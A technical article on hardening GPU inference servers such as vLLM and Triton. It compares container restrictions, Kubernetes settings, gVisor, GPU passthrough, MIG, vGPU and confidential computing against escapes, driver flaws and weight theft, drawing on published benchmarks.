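Intel's *Security: network, tokens, and cache mounts* recommends filling the caches first and then mounting them read-only in the serving container, so that an intruder can't alter weights that other servers will load. This is easy for the weights, since the server only reads them. A read-only compilation cache is harder to manage, because a new vLLM version or a changed setting may require new files.

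### Shared memory and GPUs

The hard part of replacing `--ipc=host` with `--shm-size` is choosing the size. Red Hat's guide to its version of vLLM, *Getting started*, uses 4 GB and suggests 8 GB if problems occur. A user on vLLM's forum reports in *What should be /dev/shm size for larger models* that models with more than 20 billion parameters crashed at startup with 8 GB and worked with 16 GB. This is one person's experience, but the size is a maximum and not a reservation, so a generous value does little harm on a machine with plenty of memory.

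On Kubernetes, vLLM's own example uses a memory-backed volume instead. Data in this volume counts towards the container's memory limit, so the limit has to be high enough to include it.

To attach only the first GPU, the operator replaces `--gpus all` with `--gpus '"device=0"'`. On Kubernetes, the operator requests a number of GPUs for the container, and the cluster assigns specific ones. If a model is split over four GPUs, the server won't start with fewer.

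### Tokens and network traffic

The server needs a Hugging Face token only to download models with restricted access. A separate job can download the model beforehand, so the server never has the token. The operator should then mount only that model's directory, because the full Hugging Face directory may contain a stored token. vLLM will then use the directory path as the model's name, so requests that use the old name will fail unless the operator sets that name with `--served-model-name`.

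Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps the cluster token out of the pod. This should break nothing unless the operator has installed an add-on that calls the Kubernetes API.

The vLLM project advises blocking incoming traffic to every port except the API server's. The published command opens port 8000 on all of the host's network interfaces. Changing `-p 8000:8000` to `-p 127.0.0.1:8000:8000` makes the port reachable only from the host, where a reverse proxy can run. On Kubernetes, a network policy can allow incoming traffic only from the proxy. The cluster's network software has to support these policies, because Kubernetes accepts a policy even if nothing enforces it.

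If the model runs across several machines, the policy must still let them reach each other's internal ports, preferably over the isolated network that vLLM recommends.

Blocking outgoing traffic keeps an intruder away from the cloud metadata service and other internal systems, but it also stops the server from downloading models and fetching images that users link to. The operator can download the model in advance. To supply images, clients can include them in the request, or the operator can allow connections to a single storage server.

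An intruder could still send data out in the server's answers. If the proxy limits each client to 1 MB per second, copying a 140 GB model through one client would take about 39 hours, compared with two minutes over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection.

### The finished Kubernetes configuration

The configuration below combines these changes except the network policy, which is a separate object. The operator has to fill in the image digest and create the `model-store` volume with the model already in it.

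```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: inference
  labels: {app: inference}
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 2000
    runAsGroup: 0
    fsGroup: 0
    seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
  containers:
  - name: server
    image: vllm/vllm-openai@sha256:<digest>
    args:
    - --model=/models/Qwen3-0.6B
    - --served-model-name=Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B
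    env:
    - {name: HF_HUB_OFFLINE, value: "1"}
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      capabilities: {drop: [ALL]}
    resources:
      limits: {nvidia.com/gpu: 1, memory: 32Gi}
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: models, mountPath: /models, readOnly: true}
    - {name: home, mountPath: /home/vllm}
    - {name: tmp, mountPath: /tmp}
    - {name: shm, mountPath: /dev/shm}
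  volumes:
  - name: models
    persistentVolumeClaim: {claimName: model-store}
  - {name: home, emptyDir: {}}
  - {name: tmp, emptyDir: {}}
  - name: shm
    emptyDir: {medium: Memory, sizeLimit: 8Gi}
```

These settings shouldn't noticeably slow the model down, because they don't change how the GPU computes. But vLLM, NVIDIA and Kubernetes publish no measurements of how the settings affect speed or how many break-ins they prevent. In TheDuyIT's tests, vLLM served a model under user ID 2000, but the tests didn't include a read-only file system or dropped capabilities. Operators should test the whole configuration with their own model before relying on it.

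### User namespaces

Kubernetes, like Docker, can use user namespaces to map root in a container to an ordinary account on the host. It also gives each pod on the machine different IDs. The feature became stable in April 2026, according to Kubernetes (2026). An operator turns it on by adding `hostUsers: false` to the pod spec, without changing the image.

Earlier versions had to change the owner of every file in a volume, which could take a very long time for large volumes. The kernel now translates the IDs when it mounts the volume, without changing the files.

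Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* lists several restrictions that matter for inference servers:

- The host normally needs Linux 6.3 or later.
- The pod can't use the host's network or IPC namespace, so the equivalent of `--ipc=host` has to go.
- The pod can't mount NFS volumes, a common way to share files between machines. An operator who keeps models on NFS has to copy them to another kind of storage.
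- User IDs must be between 0 and 65,535 by default. vLLM's account fits, but the ID in vLLM's OpenShift-style example, 1000540000, doesn't.

Kubernetes also stops enforcing its rule against running as root in these pods, because their root account has no special rights on the host. An operator who relies on that rule could end up with a process running as root inside the container, where it can still alter the server's files.

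The Kubernetes guide doesn't cover GPUs. A remapped account should be able to open NVIDIA's device files unless the host limits them to one group. In that case access should fail, because the container's groups no longer match the host's. In *Can't access to cuda on containers using usernamespace mapping*, a user reports that CUDA stopped working on a Jetson, an embedded NVIDIA computer, after Docker began remapping user IDs. Jetsons use different driver software from servers, so this is weak evidence about data-center machines.

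According to Kubernetes, user namespaces made several high-severity and critical vulnerabilities unexploitable, which is the best evidence for using them. They would also have made CVE-2024-0132, the first of the Toolkit flaws, less severe, because root in the container would not have had root access to the host's files. They probably wouldn't have stopped CVE-2025-23266, because the attacker's code ran in a helper outside the container.

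User namespaces don't mitigate vulnerabilities in the GPU driver, since an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore its user IDs. The Kubernetes project's own posts are inconsistent about kernel flaws. The April announcement presents user namespaces as an answer to escapes through the kernel as well as through badly configured mounts, but a September post, Kubernetes (2026), states that they don't mitigate kernel vulnerabilities.

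### Rootless containers

In a rootless setup, the container software also runs under an ordinary account. If a malicious image exploits that software, the attacker gets that account's privileges on the host instead of root's. Kubernetes moved its support for rootless setups to beta in version 1.37. The September post lists five past flaws in container software as reasons for the feature, including a 2026 containerd flaw that let an image run commands on the host through its labels.

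Rootless mode should extend the same protection to the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, because the toolkit's helpers would no longer run as root. This is an inference from how rootless mode works, and NVIDIA hasn't published a test against the known escapes.

GPUs work in rootless containers, but setting them up takes more effort. NVIDIA documents rootless Docker, which needs a setting that stops the Toolkit from managing device permissions. For Podman, an alternative to Docker, the blogger pengguanya found that the operator must first generate a CDI description of the GPUs, because no root helper is available to add them at launch.

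Rootless Kubernetes was much harder to set up with GPUs, at least in February 2025. The blogger vsoch got ordinary Kubernetes working on Google Cloud in under an hour, but needed two and a half days for the rootless version. NVIDIA's GPU Operator repeatedly broke the setup. CDI and NVIDIA's simpler device plugin eventually worked, and a small PyTorch training program ran. This was one prototype on old V100 GPUs, and Kubernetes has improved its rootless mode since then.

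Red Hat's example runs vLLM with rootless Podman, CDI and private shared memory, which makes it much safer than vLLM's own example. But the command includes `--security-opt=label=disable`, which turns off SELinux's separation between the container and the host. Red Hat also has the operator launch the container from an account with sudo rights. An intruder who escapes the container would get that account and may find a way to use those rights, so a dedicated account without sudo would be better.

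### Limits inside the server

vLLM's `--allowed-media-domains` option restricts which websites the server will fetch images and videos from. The operator should also set `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0`, because an approved site could otherwise redirect the server to a forbidden address.

Restricting media downloads to approved sites protects internal services better than it protects against malicious files. vLLM's example list includes github.com, where anyone can upload a video. A file from an approved site can still exploit a decoder, as can a file sent inside the request.

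Other limits prevent a small request from using up the server's memory. A request can contain a few hundred bytes of precomputed model input that expand to hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM now checks the expanded size before expanding the input and rejects anything above 2 GB. It also limits the number of answers per request, but the default limit is 16,384. The vLLM project suggests 64 or 128 for public servers, which would be a more sensible default for nearly everyone.

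The operator should block remote code by leaving `trust_remote_code` off. Intel's image has a setting that overrides every other source of this option, so a cluster can use it to keep the option off on all servers. But the server enforces this setting itself, so a bug in the server can bypass it, as with the hardcoded permission described in NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*. The container's restrictions still apply when that happens.

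Triton can require a secret for chosen groups of functions. An operator can let everyone request inference but reserve loading models and registering shared memory for administrators. According to NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs*, this feature is still in beta. Triton accepts requests over HTTP and gRPC and has separate options for each, so restricting only one leaves the same functions open through the other.

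By default, Triton also keeps the same set of models from startup until it is restarted. It can instead check the repository for changes or load models on request, but NVIDIA warns that both can lead to code execution. The default stops an outsider from adding a model through the API, but someone who can write to the repository can still add one and wait for the next restart.

### Should the projects or the operators be responsible?

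NVIDIA states that the security of a Triton deployment is "the responsibility of the developer building and deploying that solution". vLLM likewise expects the operator to provide the isolated network and the proxy. vLLM's *Security Policy* rates code execution that depends on a multi-machine setup or privileged network access as high, not critical. (The project handles both levels in the same way, by preparing the fix in private.)

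This division makes sense because an inference server can't determine which clients are trustworthy or which network is private. Most companies already handle logins and encryption in a proxy, and repeating this in every server would add code and chances for mistakes. Stricter defaults also break existing installations, which is why vLLM's image still starts as root.

vLLM's early guide *Deploying with Docker* described the image as designed to run as root and invited contributions to change that. So the root default began as unfinished work and was later kept for compatibility.

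The argument for safer defaults is that many operators copy the first command that works, and that some protections are easier to build into the server. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4*, an advisory on vLLM's media downloads, argues that outside software can't easily tell the server's legitimate requests from those an attacker caused. This is a strong argument for servers that need to fetch many things, but it doesn't apply to the hardened example, where the operator can block all outgoing connections.

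Other projects show that stricter defaults are practical. OpenVINO blocks media links unless the operator approves their domains, though it too requires no login by default. PyTriton, NVIDIA's Python interface to Triton, has protected its management functions with an automatically generated token since version 0.7.0, according to its *Deployment Guide*. Inference still requires no token, so most clients notice no difference. One setting restores the old behavior. This default would have blocked the attack that Wiz found on Triton, because an outsider without the token couldn't have registered the server's private memory.

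vLLM should do the same wherever the cost is small. It could replace `--ipc=host` in its main command with a private region, make `--user 2000:0` part of the first example, and refuse media links until the operator lists some domains. The first two would change only the documentation. The isolated network has to remain the operator's job, because no default in vLLM can create one.

### Which controls work against which attacks?

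In the table, "prevents" means the control normally stops the attack, and "limits" means it makes the attack harder or less useful to the attacker. A media flaw, an open internal port and a hostile model all let attackers run code in the server, so the container settings have much the same effect on each. No control in the table stops an attack through a driver flaw. Stopping one requires a driver update or a boundary that doesn't share the host's kernel. The ratings are based on how the controls work, because nobody has tested them all against real attacks.

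| Control | Media flaw | Open port | Hostile model | Toolkit escape | Driver flaw | Theft of weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | The intruder lacks root, but the server's account can read the weights and use the driver |
| No privilege gain, no capabilities, seccomp filter | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | They restrict code in the container, not the Toolkit's helpers or GPU commands |
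| Read-only file system | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | The intruder can't alter the software, but a malicious image already contains the attacker's files |
| Private shared memory | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | Other programs' shared data is out of reach |
| Only the GPUs needed | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | Other GPUs are out of reach, but one is enough to attack the driver |
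| No cluster or download token | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | Limits | The intruder can't use these tokens to start a malicious container or download other private models |
| Incoming traffic only through a proxy | No effect | Prevents | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits | Internal ports are closed, and the proxy can slow down large answers |
| No outgoing traffic | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | Limits | The server can't fetch a malicious file, and the intruder can't easily send data out |
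| Approved media domains | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Files inside requests and on approved sites still get through |
| Remote code off | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | It blocks code in the repository unless a bug ignores the setting |
| Triton's restricted functions and fixed repository | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | Outsiders can't load a model, but someone with write access to the repository can still plant one |
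| User namespace | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | Root in the container has no special rights on the host, but some Toolkit helpers run outside the namespace |
| Rootless container software | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | An escape gives the attacker an ordinary account, unless it takes over the kernel |

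## What do sandboxes, virtual machines and GPU partitioning add?

A virtual machine with its own GPU moves the GPU driver out of the host's kernel, so a driver flaw no longer gives an attacker direct access to the host. Container settings can't provide this protection. The gVisor sandbox, Multi-Instance GPU and vGPU software each block some other attacks, but they leave NVIDIA code on the host that an attacker could exploit.

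Sandboxes, virtual machines and GPU partitions don't protect the weights and prompts from an intruder in the server process, because each one surrounds the whole server. An operator would have to isolate parts of the server from each other to protect the weights and prompts.

### gVisor filters GPU commands but still forwards them

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls itself. It needs the host's kernel for some of the work, but a strict seccomp filter limits which calls it can make. To exploit a flaw in Linux, an attacker normally has to take over the Sentry first and then find a way past the filter.

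According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, however, the Sentry copies each GPU command and passes it to the real NVIDIA driver in the host's kernel. Each ioctl command has a number that a seccomp filter can check, and gVisor allows only the commands that its developers saw real GPU programs use.

gVisor stops attacks on driver flaws in commands it blocks, but if ordinary CUDA programs need the vulnerable command, it forwards the attack to the host. The project says gVisor is "much less effective" against driver flaws and tells users to keep the driver updated. Nobody seems to have published how many of the 98 driver flaws from September 2026 were in commands that gVisor allows, the figure an operator would most want. gVisor doesn't affect Rowhammer attacks, because programs run on the GPU exactly as they would without it.

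Under Docker, gVisor works with the NVIDIA Container Toolkit's older, deprecated setup method, so a malicious image can probably still attack the Toolkit's helpers during startup.

gVisor calls the cost in speed "negligible" but gives no figures. This is plausible for a busy model, which spends most of its time computing on the GPU. gVisor's *Performance Guide* adds that reading and writing memory costs nothing extra once the Sentry has set up the mapping. But Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for a Kubernetes service built on gVisor, warns that programs making many small system calls may need more powerful machines. vLLM's processes constantly exchange small messages, so an operator should measure the effect, especially with a small model.

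Maintenance is probably the larger drawback. NVIDIA can change the format of its driver's commands in any release, so each version of gVisor supports only certain driver versions. An operator who urgently needs a driver fix may have to wait until gVisor supports it. Google Cloud makes sure its service supports the latest driver it offers for each GPU, so the service is easier to maintain than a private installation.

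GPU support has improved a lot since gVisor (2023) reported testing only some PyTorch programs on four types of GPU. Google Cloud now also lists the H200 and B200 as supported by its gVisor service. The service doesn't support RDMA, which lets a network card access GPU memory directly, so it is a poor fit for a large model spread over several machines.

### A virtual machine with a whole GPU

Kata Containers is open-source software that runs each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine of its own. The operator can give this machine a whole GPU, a method called passthrough:

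1. On the host, a placeholder driver called vfio-pci takes control of the GPU in place of NVIDIA's driver.
2. The hypervisor gives the virtual machine direct access to the GPU.
3. The IOMMU limits the GPU to the virtual machine's part of the host's memory.
4. NVIDIA's driver starts in the virtual machine's own kernel, the guest kernel. In the setup described in Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU*, the driver and its libraries are part of the guest's system image.

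In a virtual machine, an attacker who exploits the driver controls the guest kernel. If the machine runs only one inference server, an intruder already in that server gains little from this. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the hardware that separates the guest from the host. If the Toolkit's helpers run in the guest, an attack on them stays there too.

Passthrough should also confine the Rowhammer attacks on GPU page tables to the guest, because the GPU can reach only the guest's memory. This depends on the IOMMU, which is turned off on some hosts. Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* describes a plugin that does not start in passthrough mode unless the IOMMU is on.

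Virtual machines on one host still share the hypervisor, and a GPU may pass from one customer to the next. The attackers at NHN Cloud reached a hypervisor, so the boundary between virtual machines can fail as well.

Measured slowdowns vary. *MaLV-OS* (2025) found that training on one to eight GPUs took 13% longer on average in a virtual machine than directly on the server. The slowdown was greater for recent models on faster GPUs. But these GPUs were busy only 18% to 62% of the time, which suggests that the programs were often waiting for the CPU. A server that keeps its GPU busy might slow down less.

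*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that a plain virtual machine reduced performance by 1.8% to 5.4% when the model ran on the CPU alone. That test did not cover a current vLLM server on a recent GPU, so a loss of a few percent there is a guess, though a reasonable one.

Each virtual machine also needs memory for its own kernel. The host has to reserve the guest's memory in full, because the GPU may access any part of it at any time.

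GPU passthrough takes work to set up. Kata's default guest kernel has no GPU support, according to Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata*, so an operator who doesn't use a prepared image has to build a kernel. Cozystack's *GPU Passthrough Fails on a Host with a Pre-installed NVIDIA Driver* explains that the setup may never finish if the host already has NVIDIA's driver installed. The Kubernetes passthrough feature was still in alpha and off by default in mid-2026.

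Models that need several GPUs were a problem for longer. An April 2026 draft of NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* still described passing a single GPU to each virtual machine. The guide now also covers NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs, so splitting a model across several GPUs should be possible.

Passthrough makes driver updates easier, because the operator can restart one virtual machine with a new driver and leave the others running.

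### Multi-Instance GPU and time-sharing

Giving a small model a whole GPU is wasteful. The simplest way to share a GPU is time-sharing, in which several programs take turns. Each program has its own page tables, but the programs share the GPU's memory and cache, so one program can fill the memory and make the others fail.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) can divide an A100 or H100 in hardware into up to seven instances, each with its own computing units, cache and memory. The smallest instance on an 80 GB H100 has about 10 GB, too little for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each (14 GB). That model needs a 20 GB instance, and at most four of those fit on the card. An instance can't use its neighbors' idle capacity.

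MIG protects users of the same GPU from each other much better than time-sharing does. Google Cloud recommends against time-sharing in its sandbox because the GPU doesn't fully isolate the pods. Lin and colleagues assume that a Rowhammer attacker may share a cloud GPU with the victim through time-sharing. But MIG wouldn't help on the cards they successfully attacked. Those are workstation models, and *GPU-Virt-Bench* (VG and PS, 2025) notes that MIG is limited to high-end data-center GPUs.

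MIG doesn't protect the host. Two containers on separate MIG instances still send commands to the same driver in the same kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel controls both containers. Adding gVisor doesn't easily solve this, because gVisor doesn't support the device files that MIG mainly uses.

For cards without MIG, tools such as HAMi-core divide a GPU in software. VG and PS, whose company makes a competing product, BUD-FCSP, report that these tools reduce throughput by 10% to 20% and provide only approximate isolation. HAMi-core intercepts calls to the CUDA library inside the container, so an intruder there can probably bypass it by sending commands to the driver directly. It is useful for dividing a GPU among colleagues, but it isn't a security boundary.

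### vGPU and the critical flaw of September 2026

NVIDIA's vGPU software divides one card among several virtual machines. It requires one NVIDIA driver on the host and another in each guest, as Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* describes. The host software includes the Virtual GPU Manager, which shares out the card and handles requests from the guests. An attacker with root in a guest can send malformed requests to the manager. Passthrough removes this code from the host.

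The manager has had serious flaws. In one, CVE-2025-23284, a malicious guest could overflow a buffer and perhaps run code (GCVE, 2025). In another, from May 2026, the manager used memory after releasing it (MITRE, *CVE-2026-24200*).

The worst vGPU manager flaw so far, CVE-2026-47574, was among the 114 flaws that NVIDIA published on 30 September 2026. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that it affects the manager on Linux and has a severity score of 9.9. Desktop users with older graphics cards don't run this manager, although the headline calls the update critical for those cards.

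HardverFokusz.hu lists 114 flaws in the driver and vGPU, 16 of them in vGPU. Of the 114, one was critical, 76 were high severity and 37 were medium. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) lists 63 of the 98 driver flaws as high severity and 35 as medium. By subtraction, vGPU had one critical flaw, 13 high and two medium, so 14 of its 16 flaws were high or critical, a larger share than in the driver.

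Neither article explains what an attacker could do with CVE-2026-47574. If NVIDIA used CVSS version 3.1, a score of 9.9 typically means that someone with an ordinary account can take complete control of something beyond the vulnerable software. An escape from a guest to the host would fit, but that is a guess based on the score.

vGPU is still safer than giving strangers containers on one host, because a guest can attack the manager but has no direct access to the rest of the host's kernel. It is weaker than passthrough, and the operator has to keep two sets of drivers up to date.

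### Confidential computing protects data from the host

Confidential computing mainly protects a customer's data from whoever controls the host, rather than the host from the customer. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys the host doesn't have. NVIDIA's version encrypts data travelling between this virtual machine and the GPU and, on recent hardware, between GPUs. Before sending any data, the customer can check a signed record of the software the machine has loaded.

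A protected virtual machine helps if an attacker takes over the host, for example another customer who has escaped from a container. That attacker could shut the virtual machine down but shouldn't be able to read its memory. The protection doesn't keep attackers out of the server inside. If an attacker takes over vLLM with a malicious video, their code runs inside the virtual machine and can read the prompts and weights there.

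Published throughput losses range from almost nothing to more than a third. The table includes results from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

| Study | GPUs | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | LLM inference, various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
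| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM 0.22, batch of 8 | 33% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B on standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B on patched SGLang, 256-token answers | Under 1% |
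| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 on patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 on patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |

Wang and colleagues report larger drops, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower result. For Mistral-7B, throughput fell 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second. The first token also took 22% longer to arrive with Mistral-7B and 28% longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

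Asad and Grunseid's tests explain much of the range. The GPU computes at nearly full speed, but encrypting the command adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU submits a piece of work. vLLM submitted about 185 pieces for each round of tokens, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds in total. The measured time per round rose by almost the same amount, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Rounds take longer with larger batches, so the same delay is a smaller share of the time.

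A program can reduce the delay by recording many pieces of work as one unit, called a CUDA graph, and submitting them together. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. vLLM already uses CUDA graphs but splits them at every attention layer, so most of the delay remains.

Standard SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. With confidential computing, it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. The patched version moves the copying to a separate worker.

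Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and presumably want the performance loss to look small, but they also published results showing larger losses. Their main figure of 1% to 3% applies to well-configured servers generating fairly long answers. On eight GPUs, with 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers, the loss was about 14%. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity for a single H100, which is a safer starting point for anyone who hasn't tested their own workload.

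Confidential computing uses only 700 MB of memory on a B200, but it slows model loading. Asad and Grunseid report transfer speeds of about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 GB per second normally. At those speeds, loading 140 GB of weights would take 14 to 40 seconds instead of about 3, if nothing else slowed it down. The mode also disables NVIDIA's tools for timing GPU programs, which makes performance problems harder to diagnose.

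### Splitting the server itself

vLLM's API server doesn't need the GPU or the weights to open users' images and videos, but it normally shares a container with the GPU workers. In principle, an operator could put it in a separate container with no GPU device files and only the small model files it needs, such as the one for converting text into tokens. An attacker who exploited the video decoder would then have no access to the GPU driver and no weights to steal.

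The attacker could still read every prompt and answer passing through the API server. To prevent this, the operator could decode each file in a short-lived process that has no network access and can read only that file. Web browsers have long opened untrusted content in restricted processes for similar reasons. The decoder would return plain pixels, which are much larger than compressed video. Thirty-two frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, come to 199 MB, so the decoder should shrink the frames to the size the model needs before returning them.

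Such a split adds protection only if each part can safely read messages from the others. If the engine core unpickled messages from the API server, an intruder in the API server could take over the engine core too. TGI's router can already run on a different machine from its model server, but none of the three main projects seems to offer a complete split as a security feature.

GIFT, the research system from Shi and colleagues, is the closest published example. Because its monitor runs only approved GPU programs, an intruder in vLLM couldn't run Rowhammer code. Sending GPU calls from vLLM's virtual machine to the monitor's virtual machine reduces throughput by less than 0.5%.

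With the monitor, an operator has to trust far less code. Shi and colleagues count 5,600 lines in the monitor, compared with 146,000 in vLLM and 2.4 million in PyTorch. But in GIFT, users' devices convert prompts into tokens, so a service that accepts videos would still need a safe place to decode them.

*FlexNPU* (2026) gives further evidence that separation can add little overhead. It routes vLLM's calls to an AI accelerator through a separate program. With an 8-billion-parameter model, throughput was 988 tokens per second, compared with 978 for direct access. *FlexNPU* attributes the small gain to sending calls without waiting for each to finish. It is designed to improve scheduling, not security, and a program that forwards every call would still let an intruder run any code on the accelerator. To add protection, the program would have to block some calls, as GIFT's monitor does.

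### One company's model and a cloud full of strangers

The table compares what happens if an attacker exploits a flaw in NVIDIA's software under each approach.

| Approach | Where the driver runs | What users of the machine still share | What a flaw gives the attacker | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Host | The driver | The host, if gVisor allows the command | Only certain driver versions |
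| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Guest | The hypervisor | The guest | Whole GPUs and reserved memory |
| MIG with containers | Host | The host's kernel and driver | The host | Fixed sizes |
| Time-sharing with containers | Host | The kernel, driver and GPU memory | The host | Neighbors slow each other down |
| vGPU | Host and guest | The hypervisor and vGPU manager | The guest, or the host if the flaw is in the manager | Two sets of drivers |
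| Confidential computing with a whole GPU | Guest | The hypervisor, which can't read the data | The guest | Under 1% to 39% of throughput |

Suppose a company runs its own model on all eight GPUs of its own machine. An outsider needs a flaw in vLLM to get in, but then has the weights and the prompts, which are the most valuable things on the machine. A second flaw, in the driver, would also give the outsider control of the host.

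A virtual machine would stop only that second step. This is useful if the host holds credentials for the rest of the cluster or runs other teams' programs. If it does neither, the virtual machine protects little. Such a company would probably gain more from isolating the video decoder, because that protects the weights.

A cloud that runs strangers' containers can't rely on the first barrier, because each customer may run any code from the start, usually as root. An attacker can rent a container and then needs only one flaw in the driver to reach the host and everyone else's data. If one customer in a thousand were hostile, a host that had served 700 different customers would have had about an even chance of running a hostile customer's code (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%).

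The cloud also can't use many of the container restrictions that suit a single vLLM server, because its customers expect to install software, choose their own images, connect to the internet and run their own GPU programs. Urgent driver updates are harder too, because they interrupt every customer on the host.

A cloud provider should put each customer in a separate virtual machine with a whole GPU. For customers who need less than an H100, a smaller card is safer than a share of a large one. If the provider has to divide a card among unrelated customers, vGPU is better than containers on MIG instances, as long as the provider patches the vGPU manager quickly.
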